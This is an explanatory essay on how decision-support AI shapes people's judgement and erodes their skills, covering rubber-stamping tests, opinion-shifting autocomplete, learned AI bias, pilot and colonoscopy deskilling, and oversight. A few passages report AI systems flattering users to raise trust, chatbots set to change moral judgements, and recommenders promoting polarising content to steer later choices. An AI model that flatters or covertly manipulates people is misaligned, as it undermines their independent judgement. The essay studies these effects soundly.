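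Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones, or the bank should at least allow for the difference. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. A reviewer who does well in a test with many errors may do much worse in a normal week. The task is hardest for reviewers of very accurate systems, because they may go for days without seeing a mistake.

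Another test is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's. Suppose an officer first disagrees with the software on 200 applications, and later evidence shows that the software was right on 120 and the officer on 80. If she switches to the software's answer in 108 of the 120 and 72 of the 80, she forms an independent opinion but gives it up 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. If she switches in 108 of the 120 but only 24 of the 80, she is using the software's answer as evidence.

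This takes longer, because the officer has to read every file without help. People may also stick to an answer they have written down, which would make them less willing to accept a correct recommendation. A bank could do this for a random sample of files, although officers who know which files are in the sample may read those more carefully.

The most direct test of replacement is to vary the recommendation and the facts separately. Testers can give comparable officers the same file with different recommendations and measure how often the decision follows the recommendation. They can then keep the recommendation the same and change an important fact in the file, such as whether roadworks explain a bad quarter. If the decision changes with the recommendation but never with the facts, the software is deciding, even though an officer signs. If it changes with both, the officer is at least reading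 the file, and the planted errors can show whether she reads it well enough to help the baker.

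## Shaping: how a machine changes the judgement a person goes on to make

A loan officer can pass every test for rubber-stamping even if the software has changed how she judges applicants. Those tests compare her decisions with the software's recommendations, or with the view she formed before seeing them. After ten years of seeing the software's scores, her first view may already match its recommendation, in which case she would appear to be judging independently.

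This is shaping, because the software has changed the standards she uses to decide. Informing gives a person a fact to weigh by the standards they already have. Learning that the roadworks end in May could change the officer's answer about the baker, but not her idea of a good borrower. Persuading means giving a person reasons for a conclusion, and they can usually tell that someone is arguing and argue back. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) notes that some philosophical accounts of manipulation stress the manipulator's intentions and others the manipulator's carelessness.

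These categories overlap, because persuasion and manipulation are ways of influencing people, while shaping is about what the influence changes. A chatbot that persuades the officer to stop caring about refused borrowers also shapes her later decisions. A form with only two buttons shapes her decision even if nobody meant it to. Shaping in this sense is very common, and much of it is harmless.

A machine can shape a person's judgement in four ways. The first is by selecting the options and cases the person sees, as when a map app shows three ways to work and leaves out the canal path. The second is by framing information. A budgeting app can accurately describe the same habit as a £4 daily coffee or as £1,460 a year. Framing affects experts too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites studies in which physicians chose surgery more often after reading its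 survival rate than after reading its death rate.

The third route changes the standard a person applies. Someone wakes up feeling rested, sees that their watch scored their sleep 62 out of 100, and concludes that they slept badly. The fourth route changes what a person values. A man starts using a language app to talk to his wife's parents, and a year later he cares more about his 365-day streak than about talking to them.

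When a machine changes which options a person sees or how they are framed, the effect can end when the person stops using the machine. Someone told about a canal path, for example, can take it without changing what they value in a route. If the machine changes the person's standards or values, the effect may last, because the person can apply them to later decisions without the machine.

### Ten candidates out of a thousand

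Suppose a thousand people apply for a job and software picks ten for a recruiter to consider. She reads all ten applications carefully, gets no advice on which is best, and decides for herself which of the ten to hire.

The recruiter can't have decided about the other 990 applicants, because she doesn't know who they are. The software evaluated each of them and the result took effect without human involvement, so under the European Commission's and the ICO's definitions, the software made those decisions. People at the firm chose what it should look for and decided that ten applicants were enough, but in doing so they didn't consider any particular applicant. The same ranking therefore replaced the recruiter's judgement about 990 people and shaped it about ten, so if the firm calls the software "decision support", that describes only its role in the decisions about those ten.

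The recruiter might answer that she was free to look at the rest. Reading all 990 at five minutes each would take her more than 82 hours, so it would be more practical to read a random sample of 100. If she finds five people she would have interviewed, the 990 probably include about 50 such people, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 112. She would then have some idea of how much her choice had depended on the software.

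Buijsman and colleagues discuss a similar case from the philosopher Karlan, in which a hiring manager uses a filter to cut 250 applicants to five or six. The manager is committed to treating candidates fairly, but such filters tend to worsen human biases, so she may act against her own values without knowing it. Her values haven't changed at this point, but years of working with the filter may change her standards. If it removes everyone with an employment gap, she never meets a good applicant who has one, and a gap may start to look like a warning sign.

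### Learning a machine's bias

Psychologists have tested whether people pick up standards in this way, using much simpler tasks than hiring. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but the first 50 participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers classified sets as sad 65% of the time.

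The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When the faces don't reliably predict people's answers, leaning towards the more common answer is an easy way to match them. When the researchers trained the network on correct answers, with 3% switched to create a slight bias towards "sad", its bias stayed at 3%.

A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased network. For each set of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change their minds. Before working with the network, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, their first answers were "sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last of six blocks. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they weren't copying it. People who saw other participants' answers instead of the network's showed no such drift.

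The difference came partly from the network's more biased answers and partly from its label as an AI. Participants who were told that the network was another person answered "sad" only 55.3% of the time by the last block, and those who were told that human answers came from an AI did so 54.6% of the time.

People can learn good habits in the same way. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going from left to right. Working with an accurate algorithm cut the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high raised their bias from 0.6 points to 2.7. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, though the two had influenced them equally.

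Glickman and Sharot also used the commercial image generator Stable Diffusion. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced White men 85% of the time. Participants were asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the White man in 32% of trials before seeing such pictures and 38% afterwards. A control group who saw abstract patterns showed no increase. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* found that AI recommendations could reverse users' gender stereotyping as well as amplify it.

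### Suggestions that arrive while people write

A writing assistant can also shift the opinions of the person using it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to argue for one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey both moved towards that side.

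A larger study appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments on questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. Those who saw biased autocomplete suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without them. This happened even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

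In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. A suggestion typically appeared when the writer had paused for two seconds, often before they had worked out their own next point. Writers then stopped looking for ideas and started judging whether they agreed with the one on the screen. Topics that came up in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly.

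The writers felt in full control because they could edit everything. Much like the recruiter, they chose freely among the ideas in front of them, without knowing what they would have thought of on their own.

Warnings did not help. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that Mor Naaman, whose team ran the *Science Advances* study, said they had tried telling people about the bias both before and after the task. Open persuasion seems easier to resist. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of views that most economists reject. It was less persuasive when people had first read that its training data favoured the other party. The comparison is loose because the two studies used quite different warnings. But it is harder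 for people to discount an idea they believe is their own than an argument from a source they distrust.

### A prediction that nobody made

The machines in these experiments supplied an answer or a sentence, but Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, found an effect when the machine supplied neither. They used a version of Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle in decision theory. Box A held $1. Participants were told that Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both, though no AI had made a prediction. They knew that the contents of Box B were fixed before they chose, so taking both boxes would always pay $1 more than taking only Box B.

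Across two studies with 801 people, about 43% of those who heard about the AI gave up the guaranteed dollar. When a random device filled Box B instead, 26% did so in the first study and 15% in the second. The cost averaged 43 cents a person, which is 43% of the $1 that someone taking both boxes gets if Box B is empty, or 11% of the $4 they get if it is full.

Some philosophers think that taking one box is rational if the predictor is good enough, because choosing one box is then evidence that it contains the $3. If the predictor is right with probability q, the expected payoff by this reasoning is 3q dollars for one box and 4 − 3q dollars for both, so one box is better only when q is above two-thirds. Participants in the second study, who had no information about the AI's record, estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average. A person with that estimate should have taken both boxes, even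 by this reasoning.

Belief in the prediction changed how some people thought about the choice, which makes this a case of framing. Predictions by humans can have the same effect. In a third study, 303 people considered everyday versions of the problem, such as a job interview. They gave up the sure gain in 27% of cases when an AI had predicted their choice, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had. In a fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, the share taking only one fell across the rounds but was still 31% in the last.

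### After the machine is switched off

Unlike Naito and Shirado, Vicente and Matute tested what people do once the AI is gone. In their experiment, 243 people sorted pictures of fictional tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. The AI gave good advice except on samples with 60% dark cells, which it always got wrong. After 60 samples the researchers switched it off, and participants sorted another 25 alone. The table shows how often they were wrong about the 60% samples.

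| Group | First 60 samples | Last 25 samples, with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Had the AI, with a warning that AI can be wrong | 32% | 15% |
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

People who had used the AI without a warning made four times as many of these errors afterwards as people who had never used it. They learned the AI's error even though 81% of them said they had noticed it making mistakes, and their average estimate of its error rate was close to the truth. The warned group's error rate fell between the other two and did not differ reliably from either, so it is uncertain whether the warning helped.

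The whole session took about 13 minutes. Glickman and Sharot also tested people within a single session and leave open how long the bias lasts. The 2023 writing experiment surveyed opinions once, after the task. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) provides the best evidence on values. It asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values.

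Afterwards, people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, relative to duties and concern for others, than those who had read the text. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot. This difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone faced without AI.

Deliberate influence may last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements shifted those judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. There is also a little evidence from real workplaces. In a case study by Kwong and colleagues, cited by Vicente and Matute, clinicians who repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions unintentionally changed how they made decisions, apparently because they had guessed what its predictions were based on.

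### Values that nobody endorsed

Buijsman and colleagues argue that decision support can gradually change what professionals care about, and that this threatens their autonomy. Autonomy requires competence, and it also requires authenticity, meaning that people's values are their own. Older accounts test authenticity at a single moment, by asking whether someone endorses the values they act on. But people can sincerely endorse values that they acquired in a way they would object to. The argument therefore looks at how the values changed:

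1. People can judge whether a change in their values fits their deepest commitments only if they are able to become aware of it.
2. Working with AI can change people's beliefs and standards, and some of these changes persist after the AI has gone.
3. People often don't notice. In the 2023 writing experiment, only 10% of participants detected the assistant's bias when it matched their own opinion, and 30% when it didn't.
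4. Over many interactions, unnoticed changes can add up to values that the person never had the chance to accept or reject.

Buijsman and colleagues consider this worse than a loss of competence. It is harder to detect, and someone who tries to recover their old values has to overcome the new ones.

The fourth step has the least support. The evidence for it concerns opinions and classification errors, mostly in single sessions, and in the one experiment here that measured values directly, the change soon faded. But ten minutes spent on a stranger's dilemma may not predict how a radiologist's judgement changes after using the same tool every working day.

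Noticing that a tool is biased is different from noticing that it has changed your own judgement. Vicente and Matute's participants noticed the bias and still repeated the error. To make people more aware, Buijsman and colleagues suggest "positive friction", deliberate interruptions that prompt users to reflect. A bank could go further and ask a loan officer to decide again on 50 files she handled before the software arrived, with the names and outcomes removed. If she now refuses people she once accepted, she may say that experience has taught her to spot bad risks, or she may be dismayed. The comparison wouldn't prove that the software caused the change, but she could decide whether to stand by her new decisions.

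### What teachers and colleagues have always done

The obvious objection is that people have always acquired professional values this way. Trainee doctors learn from senior colleagues how much discomfort a test is worth, usually without noticing. Loan officers learned what to look for from paper forms long before software. If values that people pick up unawares are inauthentic, hardly any professional has authentic ones. The experiments give the objection some support. In Naito and Shirado's scenarios, human experts' predictions influenced people more than an AI's did, and Rahman and colleagues mention a 30-minute exercise whose effects on people's reported values were detectable four weeks later.

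So unnoticed influence is neither new nor always wrong, but AI's influence might differ in its scale, its uniformity, how closely it adapts to each user, or the interests of the company behind it.

Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election, but the changes would have to favour the same side. If a million people are each nudged slightly in a random direction, the effects largely cancel out.

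The evidence on uniformity is mixed, partly because the word can mean either that people all move in the same direction or that they become more alike. Rahman and colleagues found that all three companies' chatbots moved people's values in closely similar directions, but neither the values nor the advice people wrote became detectably more alike. Suppose three loan officers refuse applicants whose chance of default is above 8%, 12% and 16% respectively, and software leads each of them to lower the limit by two percentage points. They disagree as much as before, but all three now refuse more people.

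Studies of writing have found that AI can make people's work more alike. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite several in which it improved individuals' work but reduced the variety across people, and *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that AI suggestions moved people's writing toward Western styles. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which the similarity of people's essays depended on how diverse the assistant's suggestions were. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno expect convergence in decisions to depend on how many companies supply the models, how similar the models are, how differently people use them, and how often people act on the advice. They add that AI could increase variety by showing people options they would not otherwise have found.

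The best reason to treat AI differently from a teacher is that one tool can shape many people's judgement in the same way. A trainee who picks up a prejudice from one consultant will probably work later with another who doesn't share it, and may notice the difference. If both consultants learned from the same tool, the trainee loses that chance.

Personalisation reduces uniformity but makes the influence harder to spot, because colleagues who compare their experiences will not find a common pattern. Buijsman and colleagues recommend systems that adapt to each user's values, so that users don't drift towards the system's. This protects people whose values most AI systems currently represent badly. It could also entrench people's present views, since a system that adapts to its user may flatter them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a study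 by Cheng and colleagues (2026), which found that flattering AI can make people less willing to take responsibility or resolve a quarrel, while increasing their trust in the AI.

Like a senior colleague advising a trainee, a company may have an interest in what people come to believe, but it can build that interest into the tool. Kasirzadeh and Evans, cited by Buijsman and colleagues, found that recommender systems readily promote polarising political content early on because this makes users more likely to accept later recommendations. Nobody has to plan this, so it may not count as manipulation on accounts that require intent, though it could on those that require only carelessness.

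The same could happen in hiring. Suppose a vendor earns a fee whenever a candidate accepts a job quickly, and its software learns to list people who are likely to say yes. After a few years of using these lists, a recruiter may come to see eagerness as a sign of quality. She would defend that standard sincerely and would not give the vendor's fee as a reason for it.

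## Which skills are handed over with the decision

The recruiter who has come to value eagerness has picked up a new standard, but she may also have lost an ability. After years of reading only the ten applications that software selects, she may be worse at spotting a good candidate in an untidy pile of a thousand. This is deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of use, or the failure to acquire it because a machine does the work. How much it matters depends on the ability, because a decision draws on several. A loan officer uses at least five:

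| Skill | What the officer does | What software may do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees that the bakery's takings dropped in spring | Flags unusual months |
| Diagnosing | Works out that roadworks caused the drop | Estimates the chance of default |
| Carrying out | Draws up the agreement and sends the money | Fills in the forms and makes the payment |
| Valuing | Weighs the harm of refusing a good borrower | Applies a cut-off |
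| Knowing when she may be wrong | Realises she has never lent to a bakery, and asks a colleague | Shows a confidence score |

A person can lose any one of these skills and keep the others. An officer whose software flags every unusual month may stop noticing them herself but still be good at explaining the ones it flags.

### Losing a skill, never having it, and not trusting it

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "de-skilling" only for the atrophy of a skill someone once had. In principle, the remedy is simply to resume practising. A trainee who has only ever read accounts with software has no old skill to revive and needs teaching. Buijsman and colleagues add the loss of confidence, which they call metacognitive deskilling, and cite studies in which doctors became less sure of their own diagnoses after relying on AI. If a doctor's skill is intact, the best remedy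 may be to show her how often she has been right, but if it has faded, her lower confidence is accurate.

Losing a skill and never gaining it can look identical in the data. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a "skilling effect" as how well people decide without the algorithm after a period of using it, minus how well they would have decided if they had never used it. Suppose an experienced loan officer's accuracy without the software falls from 80% to 60% after a year of using it, when it would otherwise have stayed at 80%. The effect is −20 points. It is also −20 points for a trainee who starts at 60% and stays there, when a year of ordinary practice would have taken him to 80%. To tell the two cases apart, the bank would have to test both people before introducing the software.

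Employers' data on AI and skills consists mostly of records of AI use. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these records are far better evidence of people applying skills they already have than of people forming new ones. Controlled studies can measure learning, but not across whole workplaces.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial process control. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

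Monitoring the machine and taking over when something goes wrong are both hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires practice, which operators no longer get because the machine does the work. It also requires more skill than usual, because something has just gone wrong.

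Bainbridge discussed operators' manual skills separately from their thinking. An experienced operator brings a process to the right level with a few smooth adjustments. After a long spell of only watching, the same person may overshoot, correct, and wait to see what each correction does. Diagnosing a fault depends on knowledge that operators build up by trying things and seeing the results, and that they can recall quickly only if they use it often. It also depends on knowing the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has just been called in by an alarm lacks that knowledge.

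In 1983 many of the people watching automatic plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge warned that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. A plant might therefore look safe for twenty years because its operators had experience that new operators could no longer gain there. She suggested regular spells of manual control and practice on simulators, though simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults. Finally, she found it ironic that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

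### Hands and heads in the cockpit

Pilots are a good test because autopilots have done much of their flying for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the automation they could use. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who said their minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

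Margondai and colleagues call aviation the best-established template for deskilling, in which pilots largely keep their manual skills but get worse at diagnosing faults. However, a 2016 study of airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann linked weaker manual flying to a lack of recent practice. Both findings could hold if manual skills fade more slowly than diagnosis. Casner and colleagues found weak diagnosis among 16 pilots, but had no record of how well those pilots could diagnose faults before they flew automated aircraft, so some of the weakness may have already existed. The pattern offers little reassurance to loan officers or radiologists, whose work is mostly noticing and diagnosing.

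### Searching for polyps without help

The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the lining of the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected polyps on the screen, and after that it was active only on some dates. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced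 and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the patients probably still affect the result. She also notes that the study had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long doctors spend inspecting the bowel as they withdraw the scope. Without that data, we cannot tell whether the doctors looked for less time or saw less while looking.

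Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the doctors may have been overworked, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. The doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of colonoscopies did. The bigger concern is that the suspension may have changed which patients the centres were seeing.

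Margondai and colleagues report the objection that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. However, the average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about a fifth. This is the same proportion as in the main result, though with more uncertainty. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, where the average barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

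On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had it. This less noticed result is also a reason for caution. The doctors might have become so much worse at finding adenomas that the AI's help could not make up for it. Or the later patients might have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rate both with and without AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since tested for deskilling with a different design. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a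 polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse without AI than it had been at the start. But the margin of error is wide, and for the experienced doctors it is consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

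The results may also be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI has gone. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies. Doctors who get used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may search less carefully on days without one, and recover when they stop expecting it. That would be a change of habit more than a lost skill, and Osmani doubted that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The distinction makes no difference to a patient whose adenoma the doctor misses, but it matters to the hospital because a habit is probably easier to correct.

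### Learning with an assistant

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned people to learn with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

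The programmers with AI scored 17% lower, a gap of two grade points, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). The group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which is probably how they learned. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, stresses in its summary that how people used the assistant affected how much they retained. Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to identify six patterns of use.

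| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
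| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people in the top and bottom rows got their code in similar ways, and the follow-up questions took only a few extra minutes. But the bottom row represents only two people. Everyone also chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions might have learned more under any conditions.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people solved fewer problems on their own after about ten minutes with an AI assistant. Participants solved a dozen fraction problems, some with an assistant that already had the answers, and then three more without it. In the first experiment, those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 73% for the others. The researchers realised that their rules for excluding people might have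 left weaker participants in the AI group. When they fixed this and tested 585 people, the gap shrank to 71% compared with 77%. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%.

The participants with AI had probably missed the practice that the others were getting, or become less willing to make an effort, since ten minutes is too short a time to forget fractions. In the first experiment they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group, but in the second the difference was too small to be reliable. Their pay did not depend on their answers, so a trainee with a career at stake might try harder.

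*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a tutoring version that gave teacher-prepared hints and withheld the answers, and a control group had only their usual materials. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Pupils with the tutoring version did 127% better in practice and about the same as the control group in the exam. The hints prevented the harm, but almost none of the advantage in practice carried over to working alone.

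Such gaps can last. *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes another study by Hamsa Bastani's team, in which people learning chess could ask AI for help whenever they wanted. They were still behind weeks after the training ended. In interviews, learners said they had known that overusing the help would hold them back, but had asked for it anyway.

### Calculators, maps and older people

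People have had the same worry about earlier tools, and much of the evidence is reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews of calculators in schools, covering 79 and 54 studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving. In the later review, by Ellington (2003), pupils improved when they could also use calculators in the test. When they could not, results were mixed, but calculators had not held them back. The earlier review, by Hembree and Dessart (1986), found an exception: the basic skills of average pupils aged about nine or ten seemed to suffer from sustained use. Calculators may do more harm when children are still learning the skills that calculators replace.

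Margondai and colleagues also cite a review by Benge and Scullin (2025) of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults. Those who used digital technology were much less likely to have cognitive impairment, which counts against the idea that using it generally harms cognition. But people whose memory is failing may give up computers because they find them difficult, which would produce some of the same pattern. The review is also about general cognitive health, so it cannot show whether someone has kept a particular skill, such as the ability to do an audit.

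A small amount of evidence points the other way. In a study by Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and it declined faster over three years. AI may differ from a calculator mainly because it can take over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. Margondai and colleagues regard this as a hypothesis with early support. The learning trials fit it fairly well, since the harm was greatest for people who let AI do the reasoning.

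### Does delegation destroy its own oversight?

Bainbridge's ironies suggest a general argument against relying on human oversight:

1. Overseeing a machine takes the skill that the machine replaces.
2. Skills fade when people do not use them.
3. So delegating a task to a machine destroys the ability to oversee it.

Overseeing a task does not always take the same skill as doing it. Checking can be much easier, as when a programmer runs a test on code she could not have written. How much easier depends on the kind of error. A doctor can judge whether the AI has drawn a box around a real polyp by looking inside the box. But to find a polyp that the AI missed, she has to search the whole bowel, which is the task she hoped to hand over. Similarly, an officer who checks the reasons for a refusal may never find the fact that is missing from the file.

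Oversight may also need only part of a skill. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) gives the example of a physician who no longer does every calculation by hand but still has to notice when a number is clinically implausible. Some oversight doesn't require looking at individual cases. A hospital can track its detection rate each month and investigate if it drops, even if none of its managers has ever performed an endoscopy.

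The claim that unused skills fade is broadly right, but it doesn't specify which skills fade or how fast. The pilots retained their manual skills better than their cognitive ones. The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after months with AI, but they kept doing colonoscopies throughout, and the AI only helped with detection. An occasional refresher course is enough for a skill that fades over ten years, but one that fades in three months needs weekly practice.

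Even if both premises held in some workplace, a weaker overseer would not necessarily mean worse results. Suppose a bank's system makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and an officer catches 60% of them, which leaves 40. Five years later the system makes only 40 errors, and the officer, now out of practice, catches 30%, which leaves 28. The bank is better off until an update goes wrong and the system makes 300 errors. The officer now misses 210 of them, when she would once have missed 120. The bank would not see this risk in its results for ordinary months, and the better the system gets, the longer the bank may go without discovering it.

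Other machines can do some of the checking, unless they miss the same errors as the first. Training is a better answer to the argument, because it keeps people using their skills even when they delegate the decisions. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the Polish study's title, recommend scheduled "AI-off practice" and separate audits of how staff perform with and without AI.

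If the AI is effective, doctors who practise without it will miss some things it would have helped them find. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. At those rates, a hospital that turned the AI off for one examination in ten would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per thousand. It might avoid this by having doctors practise on recorded examinations instead. Turning the AI off may also make no difference, since Zhou's own hospital found no significant benefit from AI and stopped using it.

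Employers can also preserve skills by changing how people and machines divide the work. Buijsman and colleagues point to a breast-screening trial by Dembrower and colleagues (2023), in which one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either raised a concern, the patient went for further tests. The clinic found more cancers with less labour, and the radiologist stayed in practice by continuing to read whole scans. This approach works less well when the machine is meant to spare people the whole task.

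Delegation tends to weaken oversight where the errors are omissions, the skill fades quickly, and nobody pays for practice. Many workplaces meet these conditions, but an employer can change each of them.

### When nothing looks wrong

A person who has kept the skill still has to know when to use it. Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI makes this unusually hard because it rarely gives signs of failure. An AI system's wrong answer usually looks just like a right one. By contrast, a broken shovel looks and feels wrong. A radiologist running an MRI scan can see when the patient has not held their breath, and knows that the image will be poor. Pilots learn by heart what each warning light requires of them.

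Skilled users of a tool usually focus on the job and hardly notice the tool, but they stop to examine it when something feels off. Without signs of failure, they have no cue to do this. That affects their ability to know when they may be wrong, which Buijsman and colleagues regard as part of competence. A doctor may be able to correct an AI's mistake but miss it because nothing makes her doubt the output.

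A reliable confidence score would help, but tiny changes to an image can make a system give a wildly wrong answer with high confidence. Current methods of explaining AI outputs have not made users better at rejecting the wrong ones either. Buijsman and colleagues therefore propose warnings from outside the model, such as software that alerts the user when a case is unlike the examples the system learned from. Their other example is NarxCare, an American system that uses the whole purchase history of a patient asking for opioids to estimate whether they may be addicted. That history can include painkillers for a pet, so a separate check could point out prescriptions from a vet and give the doctor a reason to doubt the score.

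They acknowledge that these warnings still need testing. A warning about unusual cases won't catch mistakes in ordinary ones, and people may come to rely on the warnings, as the students in the flight simulator relied on their monitoring aid. A doctor who learns to be careful only when a warning appears has also handed over the skill of judging when to be careful.

### Moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the idea of deskilling to ethics in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She argued that people learn moral judgement through practice, much as they learn a craft. They have to face situations that call for it, act, and learn from what happens. Technology can remove those situations. Her examples include automated weapons and robots that look after the sick or elderly, which could relieve people of work that teaches courage, restraint or patience.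 She thought technology could also strengthen moral skill.

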